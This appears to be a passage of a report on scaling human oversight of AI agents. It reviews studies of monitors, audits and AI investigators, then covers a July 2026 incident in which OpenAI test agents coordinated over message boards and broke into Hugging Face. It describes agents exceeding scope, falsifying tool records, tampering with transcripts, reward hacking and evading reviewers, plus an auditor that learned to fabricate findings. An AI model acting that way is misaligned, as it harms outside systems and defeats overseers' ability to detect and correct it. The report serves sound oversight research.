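Another method saves compute by using a simple check to decide which actions a model reads. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system of this kind, meant to stop agents before they do harm. Fixed rules are applied to each action before the agent takes it. Some rules detect single actions, such as a command that matches a risky pattern, and others detect sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule fires, a model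 reads the agent's recent record and its task instructions, and labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the action, terminates the agent and saves the model's explanation as an incident report.

A language model wrote the rules. It began with a single rule that sent every consequential action to the auditing model, studied the resulting mistakes on a set of training runs, and proposed revisions over five rounds. The researchers accepted a revision only if it increased

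J = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / starting cost).

They then compared the tuned system with an auditor that read every action, using 149 runs of workplace tasks from a public benchmark, OpenAgentSafety.

| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Starting rule decides what it reads | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
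| Tuned rules decide what it reads | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and flagged half as many harmless runs, but it caught 59 of the 81 harmful runs instead of 66. It missed ten harmful runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were mouse clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model read the relevant actions but rated them too mild to flag the run.

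The false positive rates are uncertain because they are based on only four and eight flagged runs out of 68 harmless ones. The rate for the tuned system could plausibly be from 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged eight of 33 harmless runs (24.2%). Its recall was 95% on the runs used for tuning but 78% on the validation set, so the rules were partly overfitted to the tuning runs.

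The test set was also much easier than real traffic in two respects. First, the researchers kept only runs on which a rule-based checker and an AI judge agreed, and dropped those where an agent had attempted something unsafe without completing it. This probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that take reviewers longest. Second, 54% of the remaining runs were harmful. By comparison, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) of the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share.

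| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision when a model reads every action | Precision with tuned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (the test set) | 89% | 94% |
| 2% | 12% | 20% |
| 0.01% (the worked example) | 0.07% | 0.12% |

If the measured rates held in the worked example, the tuned system would raise about 59,000 false alerts a day and the full audit about 118,000. Both are far more than people could review.

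This is partly because the formula for J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. That is reasonable on a balanced test set, but in the worked example, an extra point of recall catches one more anomaly a day, while an extra point of false positives adds about 10,000 alerts. A company could use the same tuning procedure for its own traffic, but it would have to give false positives much more weight.

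### What the reviewer gets to see

Filtering can also reduce the work on each case by selecting the evidence a reviewer sees. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* when a weaker reviewer can judge the work of a stronger coding agent. The reviewers were AI models, mostly smaller or older than the agents, so the results apply to people only by analogy. Each reviewer had to accept a patch (a proposed code change), reject it, or report uncertainty. The official tests for each task, which were hidden from the agent, determined the right answer.

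Most of the defective patches left something out. In one example, the agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of query. It added a check and a test that looked sensible, but Python treats 1 as equal to true, so the code still accepted 1. Nothing in the patch points to the missing case, so a reviewer has to think of it independently.

Automated reviewers missed omissions in patches even when given the agent's full record. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted all nine patches with omissions in one set when given only the patch. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, given the full record, caught just 17% of omissions. Organising the evidence into lists of requirements and possible gaps made reviewers more likely to reject patches, whether or not they were defective. With these lists, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defects in the design set but also rejected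 86% of the acceptable patches.

Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement groundable if an independent check can establish whether the patch meets it. To measure how much such a check could help, they gave reviewers the results of the official tests. Five of the six reviewers then caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches on 122 new cases, and two of them, including GPT-4.1, made no mistakes. A company doesn't have an official answer for new work, so this result shows the most that a check could be expected to help.

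The researchers also tried to produce checks automatically. A model writes a test for the requested behaviour, and the system first runs it on the old code. If the old code passes, the system discards the test because it evidently checks nothing new. If the old code fails because the behaviour is missing, the system runs the test on the patched code. With these tests and an automatic search for errors introduced by the patch, a reviewer caught 76% of defective patches by GPT-5.4 but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. For patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 67%.

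False rejections would take up most of a human reviewer's time if defects were less common than in the study. If 10 of every 100 patches were defective, a person checking the rejections from the GPT-5.4 test would receive about 67 patches, of which 59 would be fine. Most of the false rejections occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the AI reviewer had to judge for itself. A company could save more time by sending people only the patches that failed a check, but it would then miss defects that no check exposed.

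In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told agents that they could game the scoring of research tasks, then tested whether reviewers would notice. A panel of three language models, shown only the submitted code and the reported score, caught 472 of 505 confirmed hacks (93.5%) and flagged none of 102 legitimate submissions. The 33 missed hacks tended to use less direct methods, some of which resembled ordinary research choices. Reviewers could not resolve some methods even when they inspected the full trajectory.

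This result is encouraging for reviewers with little time, because a submission is much shorter than a trajectory, but it may be too favourable. The agents had permission to cheat, and direct cheating, such as using the test answers, is usually easy to see in the code. The sample of 102 legitimate submissions is also too small to rule out a false positive rate of 3.6%, which would mean about 36,000 false alerts a day in the worked example.

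The results from Guo and colleagues and from Huang and colleagues together suggest using different evidence to check different suspicions. A trajectory can show that an agent edited a test or copied an answer, but it won't show a case the agent never considered. For finding such omissions, one well-chosen test may be more useful than hours of reading.

### Searching across records

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built a system called Meerkat to find misbehaviour that is spread across several records. Meerkat first groups similar records into clusters, then groups those into larger clusters. An AI agent receives the clusters and a safety rule written in ordinary language. It inspects clusters that look likely to contain violations, compares the records inside them and sets aside areas that appear harmless. Finally, it scores each record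 and lists the sets of records that seem to break the rule together.

The clusters narrow the search. In the hardest test, six of roughly 600 records belonged to one misuse campaign, and there are about 63 trillion possible groups of six. A campaign might consist of separate requests to encrypt a user's files, save the key and write a page demanding payment, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

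The main measure was average precision, which is higher when a method places the relevant records nearer the top of its list. Random ordering would score about 0.01 in the hardest test. On campaigns involving biology, a monitor that judged each record separately scored close to zero, while Meerkat with the model Qwen3.5 scored 0.142. A person working down Meerkat's list would still read several irrelevant records for each relevant one, but would have a realistic chance of finding the campaign.

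For ordinary reward hacking, where a single record usually contains the evidence, Meerkat consistently outperformed the single-record monitor, but by a smaller margin. An agent that searched without the clusters often failed, especially in large collections.

Meerkat's success on hard cases varied greatly from run to run. On one difficult campaign, GPT-5.4 ranked the records better than chance in 10% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 50% at its highest. The highest setting used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, but an investigator who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which, so she would have to run the search several times and check what each run found.

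Stein and colleagues also applied Meerkat to real test records and confirmed its findings by hand. In 364 records from the highest-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, the developer's software had been giving the model answers in an instructions file. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model lowered the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7% and moved the entry from first place to 14th. On CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits.

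These discoveries show that the search is useful in practice, but they do not show that a monitor reading single records would have failed. On two of the Terminal-Bench tasks, for example, the instructions file plainly contained the exact answers. The misuse campaigns are better evidence of what such a monitor misses, because the researchers designed them so that no single record was enough to reveal the misuse.

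### Deferring uncertain cases

Some systems let an agent handle cases it is confident about and send the rest to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review this requires. Their agents answered questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the researchers used a rule based on that confidence to decide which cases a clinician should review. They chose the rule that needed the least human review while meeting a reliability target on one set of cases, then tested it on another.

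One study compared 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For every 10,000 cases, Sonnet 5 would therefore need 960 fewer reviews. The most likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of when it was wrong.

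These percentages depend heavily on how good the reviewers are. If an agent passes on a share d of its cases, the reliability of the whole system is

(1 − d) × accuracy on the cases it keeps + d × reviewers' accuracy.

Suppose an agent passes on 30% of its cases and gets 80% of the rest right. Overall reliability is 84.5% if the reviewers are right 95% of the time, but 77% if they are right 70% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues' framework relies on an assumption about how well the reviewers perform. This assumption matters more than usual here because a perfect reviewer who received a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would already raise the average to 76%. The higher figure of 39.2% presumably reflects imperfect reviewers, a margin for statistical uncertainty, or both.

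Even with this much review, nearly a quarter of the verdicts could be wrong. The method also relies on the agent's stated confidence, which is a poor signal if the agent has been cheating. For example, an agent that had edited a test to make it pass could report complete confidence in the result.

### Auditing a sample

In training, an automated verifier often decides whether a model's answer earns a reward, for example by running its code against tests. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, training makes them more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that no analysis of the verifier's records can reliably detect these errors. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 programs. In one case all of them are correct, and in another 200 fail on inputs that the tests don't cover. The records are identical in both cases, so any monitor that uses only those records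 must raise an alarm equally often in each, and its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

An audit helps where collecting more of the same records doesn't, because it establishes whether a particular answer is correct. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training, making wrong answers that had been accepted less likely and correct answers more likely. In an experiment with a language model, rewards rose during ordinary training while correctness fell. The audit-based adjustment reversed this decline. They also found that auditing only part of the accepted answers was enough to reduce errors and raise correctness.

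Auditing only some of the accepted answers could save a great deal of review time. However, the theory assumes that audits are always right and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Human auditors make mistakes, and they are most likely to miss the same plausible-looking errors that fooled the verifier. The correction from audits also has to outweigh the pressure towards errors from the verifier's rewards. The experiments concerned training, so they do not show how many of its deployed agents' actions a company would have to audit.

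Rare audits might also deter misbehaviour. In Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the agent weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty for being caught. As an illustration, suppose that auditors check a share a of cases and that evidence survives with probability e. The agent gains nothing by misbehaving if

a × e × penalty > gain.

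If auditors check 1 case in 1,000 and evidence always survives, the penalty must be more than 1,000 times the gain from misbehaviour to deter it. A penalty that large would be impractical for a human employee, but a developer can set the size of the penalty when training an AI agent. If the agent can always erase the evidence, no penalty is large enough, so the developer has to make misbehaviour less rewarding or concealment harder. Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes agents that still misbehave hide their violations better.

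This is a theoretical working paper, and it is unclear how closely trained models respond to expected penalties. Its conditions are still useful for planning. Rare random audits can work only if agents can't predict which cases auditors will choose and can't alter the records auditors read.

### AI investigators

An AI investigator has a broader task than a monitor because it has to work out what happened from a large collection of records. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI agents.

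In September 2026, researchers tested such investigators against an existing human-written report on how a swarm of OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. They extracted 38 findings from the report, gave the wiki's logs to twelve models, and asked each model to explain the events in a short report. They scored each model's report mainly on how many of the findings it covered, and partly on how well its summary conveyed the story.

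Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, although it switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through many of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Astra also covered noticeably more findings when the researchers allowed it a longer report, so part of its difficulty was choosing what to include.

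An AI investigator that finds half of what happened in two hours could save people days of reading, but readers again can't tell from its report what it left out. The scores also depend on another AI model that graded the reports. Its scores were within 0.1 of the researchers' own on 26 of 30 findings, but the researchers had seen its scores when they made that comparison.

Deliberate sabotage of research is even harder to detect. *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* tested auditors on nine machine learning projects and sabotaged versions of them. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, and its first suggested fix was right 42% of the time. People working with AI assistance did slightly worse.

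Escalating a case improves the decision only if the next reviewer is better at that kind of case than the last one, and these results cast doubt on the usual assumption that people can settle what automated systems can't. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors did little better than chance. When work was flagged if auditors put the probability of sabotage at 54% or higher, they caught 51% of sabotaged research and wrongly flagged 31% of sound research. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these figures to 82% and 73%. If 1% of research were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the work that auditors considered more likely than not to be sabotaged would actually be sabotaged.

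Training can improve AI investigators, but it can also teach them to make unsupported claims. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to make them up. A simple reward for identifying a planted behaviour also failed, because the model learned to state conclusions it had not established.

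Training an auditor worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. The training also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. After this training, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on the overall measure. These auditors interviewed models instead of reading old logs, but any company that rewards a monitor for the number or severity of its alerts faces the same danger.

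### Shared blind spots

Most of these methods use one language model, the monitor, to check another, the agent. If both were trained on similar material, the monitor may miss the very mistakes the agent makes. Adding a second, similar monitor may then help little, since both monitors could miss the same mistakes.

Blind spots of this kind are hard to measure because they can also affect the test. Huang and colleagues counted a hack only when a panel of language models confirmed it, and a separate panel then tried to detect it. A hack that both panels missed was never counted, so the true miss rate may be higher than 6.5%. Other tests in which AI models help supply the labels have the same weakness, including the one Zhang and colleagues used for staged filtering.

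The test of AI investigators gives a limited example of a tendency shared by models from one developer. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to attribute the swarm to an AI company, even when the researchers changed the logs to point to Anthropic. Loyalty to OpenAI would not explain this, but the shared tendency would still leave a serious gap if a company relied on several models from one developer. Hall and Thompson consider it an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

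Using a different developer's model should help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports a test by the security company Echo, which gave the same open-source code to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. Together the models flagged 121 potential flaws, but all three agreed on only one. Their blind spots evidently differed, but the lack of agreement also makes triage difficult. People would have to examine 121 issues to review everything flagged, and would probably miss many real flaws if they reviewed only the one that all three models flagged. Each model ran only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that repeated runs of a single model would also show.

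Different models can also share practical limitations, such as refusing requests to review records. The provider's safeguards sometimes refused audit requests from Zhang and colleagues, mostly for malicious records, and the researchers counted those refusals as alerts. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label records for Hall and Thompson. A company that treated refusals as clean results would miss some of the cases that most needed review.

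Checks that don't require a model's judgment are more independent. Running a program on new inputs can expose an error that every model overlooked. Huang and colleagues reran submissions on data the agents had not seen, but some exploits passed this check too. Running a program also works only when there is something to compute, so it can't establish whether a manager would have approved an agent's decision to delete a file.

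A separate reader can sometimes catch an agent's mistakes without new information. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents usually ignored evidence of their own mistakes. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the underlying error. Wang and colleagues estimate that independent judges who read the unused evidence could have caught most of the failures, although nobody tested actual judges on these runs. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failures.

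Independence can also decline as an agent learns what reviewers look for. When reviewers caught an agent cheating, Huang and colleagues gave it up to four more attempts to evade them. Agents told only that their work had been rejected eventually evaded the reviewers in 20.3% of the 79 combinations of model and task, compared with 40.5% when they also received the reviewers' reasons and a history of their attempts. The history may explain part of the difference, but a company should still be careful about returning detailed verdicts to the agents it monitors.

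A sensible combination would use a monitor from a different developer, run a direct check wherever one exists, store records where agents can't change them, and have people review a random sample. Only the random sample can reveal a blind spot common to all the automated methods.

### Comparing the methods

The tests used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The table below shows how much work each method saved human reviewers, or the nearest available result where a test did not measure this.

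| Method | Human time saved | What is lost | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring whole records (METR; Hall and Thompson) | People skip about 95% of harmless runs | About 20% of sandbagging and some subtle reward hacking | Labelled benchmark runs; mostly artificial sandbagging |
| Staged filtering (Zhang and colleagues) | Not measured; half as many false alarms and 69% fewer tokens than a full audit | Recall falls from 81.5% to 72.8% | 149 replayed runs, 54% of them harmful; unclear cases removed |
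| Automatically generated checks (Guo and colleagues) | Not measured; few savings while false rejections remain common | About a quarter of defects missed or undecided, and two-thirds of good patches rejected | AI reviewers; Python patches by two agents |
| Reviewing submissions only (Huang and colleagues) | Not measured; reviewers skip the trajectory | 6.5% of confirmed hacks, possibly more | AI reviewers; agents had permission to cheat |
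| Searching across records (Stein and colleagues) | Not measured; people can start from a ranked list | Many irrelevant records remain; hard searches often fail | Constructed campaigns and real benchmark records |
| Deferring uncertain cases (Chatrath and colleagues) | People skip 60.8% or 70.4% of cases, depending on the agent | Up to 24% of verdicts may be wrong | 750 medical-record cases; assumed reviewer performance |
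| Auditing a sample (Moya and colleagues) | People check only some accepted answers | Errors can persist if the correction is too weak | Training experiments; audits assumed to be correct |
| AI investigators | Not measured; a first report within two hours | Roughly half of the human investigators' findings | Logs from one incident; an AI model graded the reports |

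## A case study: investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit specified flaws in software, and some of its tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says the agents first accessed the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, and announced this the next day.

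Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, then investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They described their methods and mistakes in unusual detail, so the investigation is useful evidence of what happens when people have far more to review than they can read.

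### The workload

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 trajectories, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also used about $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for access to a model.

The total length of the trajectories is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. Assume that each one contains 2 million tokens on average, that a token is about 0.75 words, and that a person reads 250 words a minute. Reading everything would then take

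1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 7.8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours.

One trajectory would take 100 hours to read. If each investigator worked 12 hours on each of the six days, the team had 216 hours, enough to read two trajectories in full. The 420 reviewers in the worked example would need about 52 days to read all the trajectories. People can skim the repetitive parts of a long record, but they read code and command output more slowly than prose. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, reading everything would have taken 60 times as long as the investigators had.

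The messages were shorter but hard to understand out of context. Reviewing the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would have taken another 175 hours at ten seconds each.

Computing speed was much less of a constraint. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could in principle read all the trajectories once in under seven minutes, but people then had to decide which of its findings to believe.

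### Delegating the reading

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents, AI agents that read and summarise other agents' records for people. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed sub-agents, which could have sub-agents of their own.

Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps through the full set of trajectories. For each sweep, the investigators specified a behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. The model went through every trajectory in sections, listed the entries that best matched the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up parts of the original records and wrote a report. The investigators read some of these reports and checked selected passages.

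A search for agents that considered warning a human reduced about 1,300 trajectories to ten candidates, which shows how much reading this could save. Three to six of the candidates were real cases, and none of those agents warned anyone.

To check the analysis, the investigators usually read passages that an analysis agent had chosen. They also read some passages at random and some that OpenAI's researchers recommended. Reading the passages the analysis agents had chosen could expose a false claim about an agent, but was unlikely to reveal an important event that the analysis agents had overlooked.

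No single trajectory showed everything that happened, so the analysis agents also had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. The resulting database held about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. METR thinks this is an overcount, probably because the database included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

The investigators could also misunderstand passages they read themselves. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. Checking individual quotations against the records might not catch this kind of mistake, because every quotation could be accurate.

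### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 trajectories and later roughly 200 more, about 285 in total. It had found them by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. Such a search is a sensible way to reconstruct the known parts of an attack, but it can miss agents whose role nobody has recognised yet.

To test the selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages and asked an analysis agent to find who had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent traced only three of these to the 285 trajectories. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also traced about 25% of a larger sample of around 300 messages about the attack. Allowing for missed matches, the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

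OpenAI then assembled a much broader set with a simpler search for trajectories from the test period that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages from the period of the attack. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact action that had produced the message. It linked another six to an agent in the set but did not find the action.

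METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. The records covered only a little over 90% of it, because some had gaps or ended early. With a sample of 100, finding 99 authors is consistent with true coverage as low as about 95%, and finding 93 exact actions is consistent with true coverage of about 86% to 97%.

In early August, OpenAI chose to continue with the 285 trajectories because collecting a fuller set would take substantially longer. It collected the fuller set after tracing a few hundred messages showed how much was missing. The tracing revealed the gap because the investigators drew the messages at random, independently of how OpenAI had selected the trajectories. Other companies could use the same approach wherever two sources of records overlap, such as network logs and agents' transcripts.

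The test had two weaknesses. An analysis agent did the tracing, and OpenAI's second search of the same 15 messages found twice as many authors as the first. The sample also came only from the main message board, so the test could not measure how much communication took place elsewhere. METR found other channels but believes they carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

### Errors in the analysis

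Some of the analysis agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early draft of a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories. The investigators eventually found these mistakes, but expect that others remain.

Misconduct could also look more innocent in a summary than in the record. One agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and described it in harmless-sounding terms. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case, it moved further from their own reading. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

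The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. It was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always emphasise the most important findings. At 400 words a page, one person would need about 27 hours to read a thousand pages once, without checking any of the claims. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. One of these sweeps looked for agents evading automated security checks, though the final report includes some examples from an earlier version of it. The analysis agents had greatly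 reduced the amount of reading, but still produced more than three people could absorb. The investigators' own report was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Agents had also falsified tool records in about 7% of the trajectories, so a reviewer could read an affected passage carefully and still misunderstand what had happened. An earlier sweep for deception missed this. The investigators noticed it in follow-up work and added a dedicated sweep, which found at least 96 affected trajectories but missed some cases, including falsification by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators had studied this agent closely, so they were more likely to notice the omission than they would have been for most other agents.

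*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes all the falsifications seen in the investigation as easy to notice. This is only partly reassuring, since subtle ones would be harder to find. METR looked for more serious falsification and found none, and it would have expected to see some intermediate cases if more serious falsification had occurred.

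How the investigators defined a behaviour also affected how common it seemed. Using a classifier, they found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scoring, were around 50%. People would have to settle such definitions before comparing one model or incident with another.

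METR had already found in May 2026 that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, and the investigation led it to a similar conclusion. It believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. Better prompts helped somewhat.

The investigators could check the analysis agents' work more easily when there was a correct answer to compare it with. For example, the trajectories lacked times for individual actions, so the analysis agents helped write a program to estimate them. The investigators tested the program by withholding about 139,000 known times and comparing them with its estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had no correct answers to use when checking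 judgments about whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

### What the analysis agents made possible

METR nevertheless says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. The reading-time estimate strongly supports this. Without analysis agents, the three investigators could have read two whole trajectories or spent 15 minutes on each of 864 passages.

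A random sample of passages would probably have shown that participation in the attack was common. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. But a small sample would probably have missed rare, decisive events, such as one agent posting working Hugging Face login details. It would also have shown little about how the agents organised themselves. The investigators needed to connect messages across many trajectories to trace instructions from one coordinating agent to the others.

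Hugging Face had used a similar method to investigate the attack from its side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that analysis agents read a log of more than 17,000 events and did in hours what would usually take days. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the login details the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which the company grouped about 17,600 recovered actions into some 6,280 clusters.

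Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and it had a more limited task than METR and Redwood Research. Its staff could check many of the analysis agents' claims against records of what had happened on their systems. METR and Redwood Research had much longer records and also had to explain why the agents acted as they did. The two cases suggest that analysis agents are most dependable for establishing what happened, and that people should spend more of their checking time on interpretations.

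Both teams also had trouble using AI models. Commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The METR and Redwood investigators faced similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity classifiers. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and test a suitable model before an incident so that they don't lose time arranging access during one.

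### What OpenAI's monitoring surfaced

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use message boards in later runs |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but let the run continue |
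| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal store of software packages | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the store offline and fixed the flaw; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests on OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders stopped the tests, and the next day connected the agents with Hugging Face |

The June 27 alert is the most informative for review capacity. It reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they correctly identified the source of the activity but judged that stopping the run was unnecessary. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. More reviewer hours might not have changed either outcome. The responders also needed a clear rule for when to stop a run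 and a way to inform the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

None of these alerts came from the attack on Hugging Face itself. The July 19 alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored with another company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI asked for the login details to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by using language models to sort through its security data.

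The agents' reasoning text would have been much more direct evidence. One agent acknowledged that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A reviewer who saw that passage would have known within a minute that something was wrong, so detecting the attack required far less human work than reconstructing it. But OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning text had focused on internal coding, not on research workloads such as ExploitGym. A company could have too few people to investigate incidents but still have enough to stop them, provided its monitors cover the right activity and its reviewers act on what they see.

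OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is a retrospective claim about a single known case. The value of the alert would also have depended on how many false alarms the same people received and whether they stopped the run, which responders had declined to do in June. METR and Redwood Research did not test the claim because their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

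OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity behind an urgent alert if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, a person reading at 250 words a minute covers 7,500 words, or 0.5% of a trajectory with 2 million tokens, so the rule does not rely on a full reading. The more false alarms responders cannot rule out in time, the more legitimate research the rule could interrupt.

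The two reports published in August also disagree on several points. METR and Redwood Research had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no opportunity to resolve the differences:

- OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. The investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked.
- OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found falsified tool records in the trajectories OpenAI gave them. The two teams may have been referring to different logs or different kinds of tampering.
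- For July 10, OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details, while METR reports two.

The disagreement about motive matters most because it affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would deter agents that want to steal them, but would do less to deter agents trying to learn about the scoring. Comparing two separate analyses took far less time than rereading the trajectories would have, and it showed which claims people should examine more closely.

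### Applying the case to routine monitoring

Routine monitoring differs from this extreme incident in ways that make review both easier and harder. The investigators knew that an attack had occurred and worked from records in which misconduct was very common, so they avoided many of the false alarms that dominate an ordinary alert queue. They could also question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But ordinary reviewers rarely have to reconstruct the dealings of 1,200 agents, and most alerts probably involve much shorter records.

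The cost of the analysis would also limit its use. The investigators spent about $300 in API credits per trajectory. At that price, analysing the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic flags each week would cost about $31 million. Most of those transcripts are probably shorter and would cost less, but a company would still have to choose which cases to analyse this closely.

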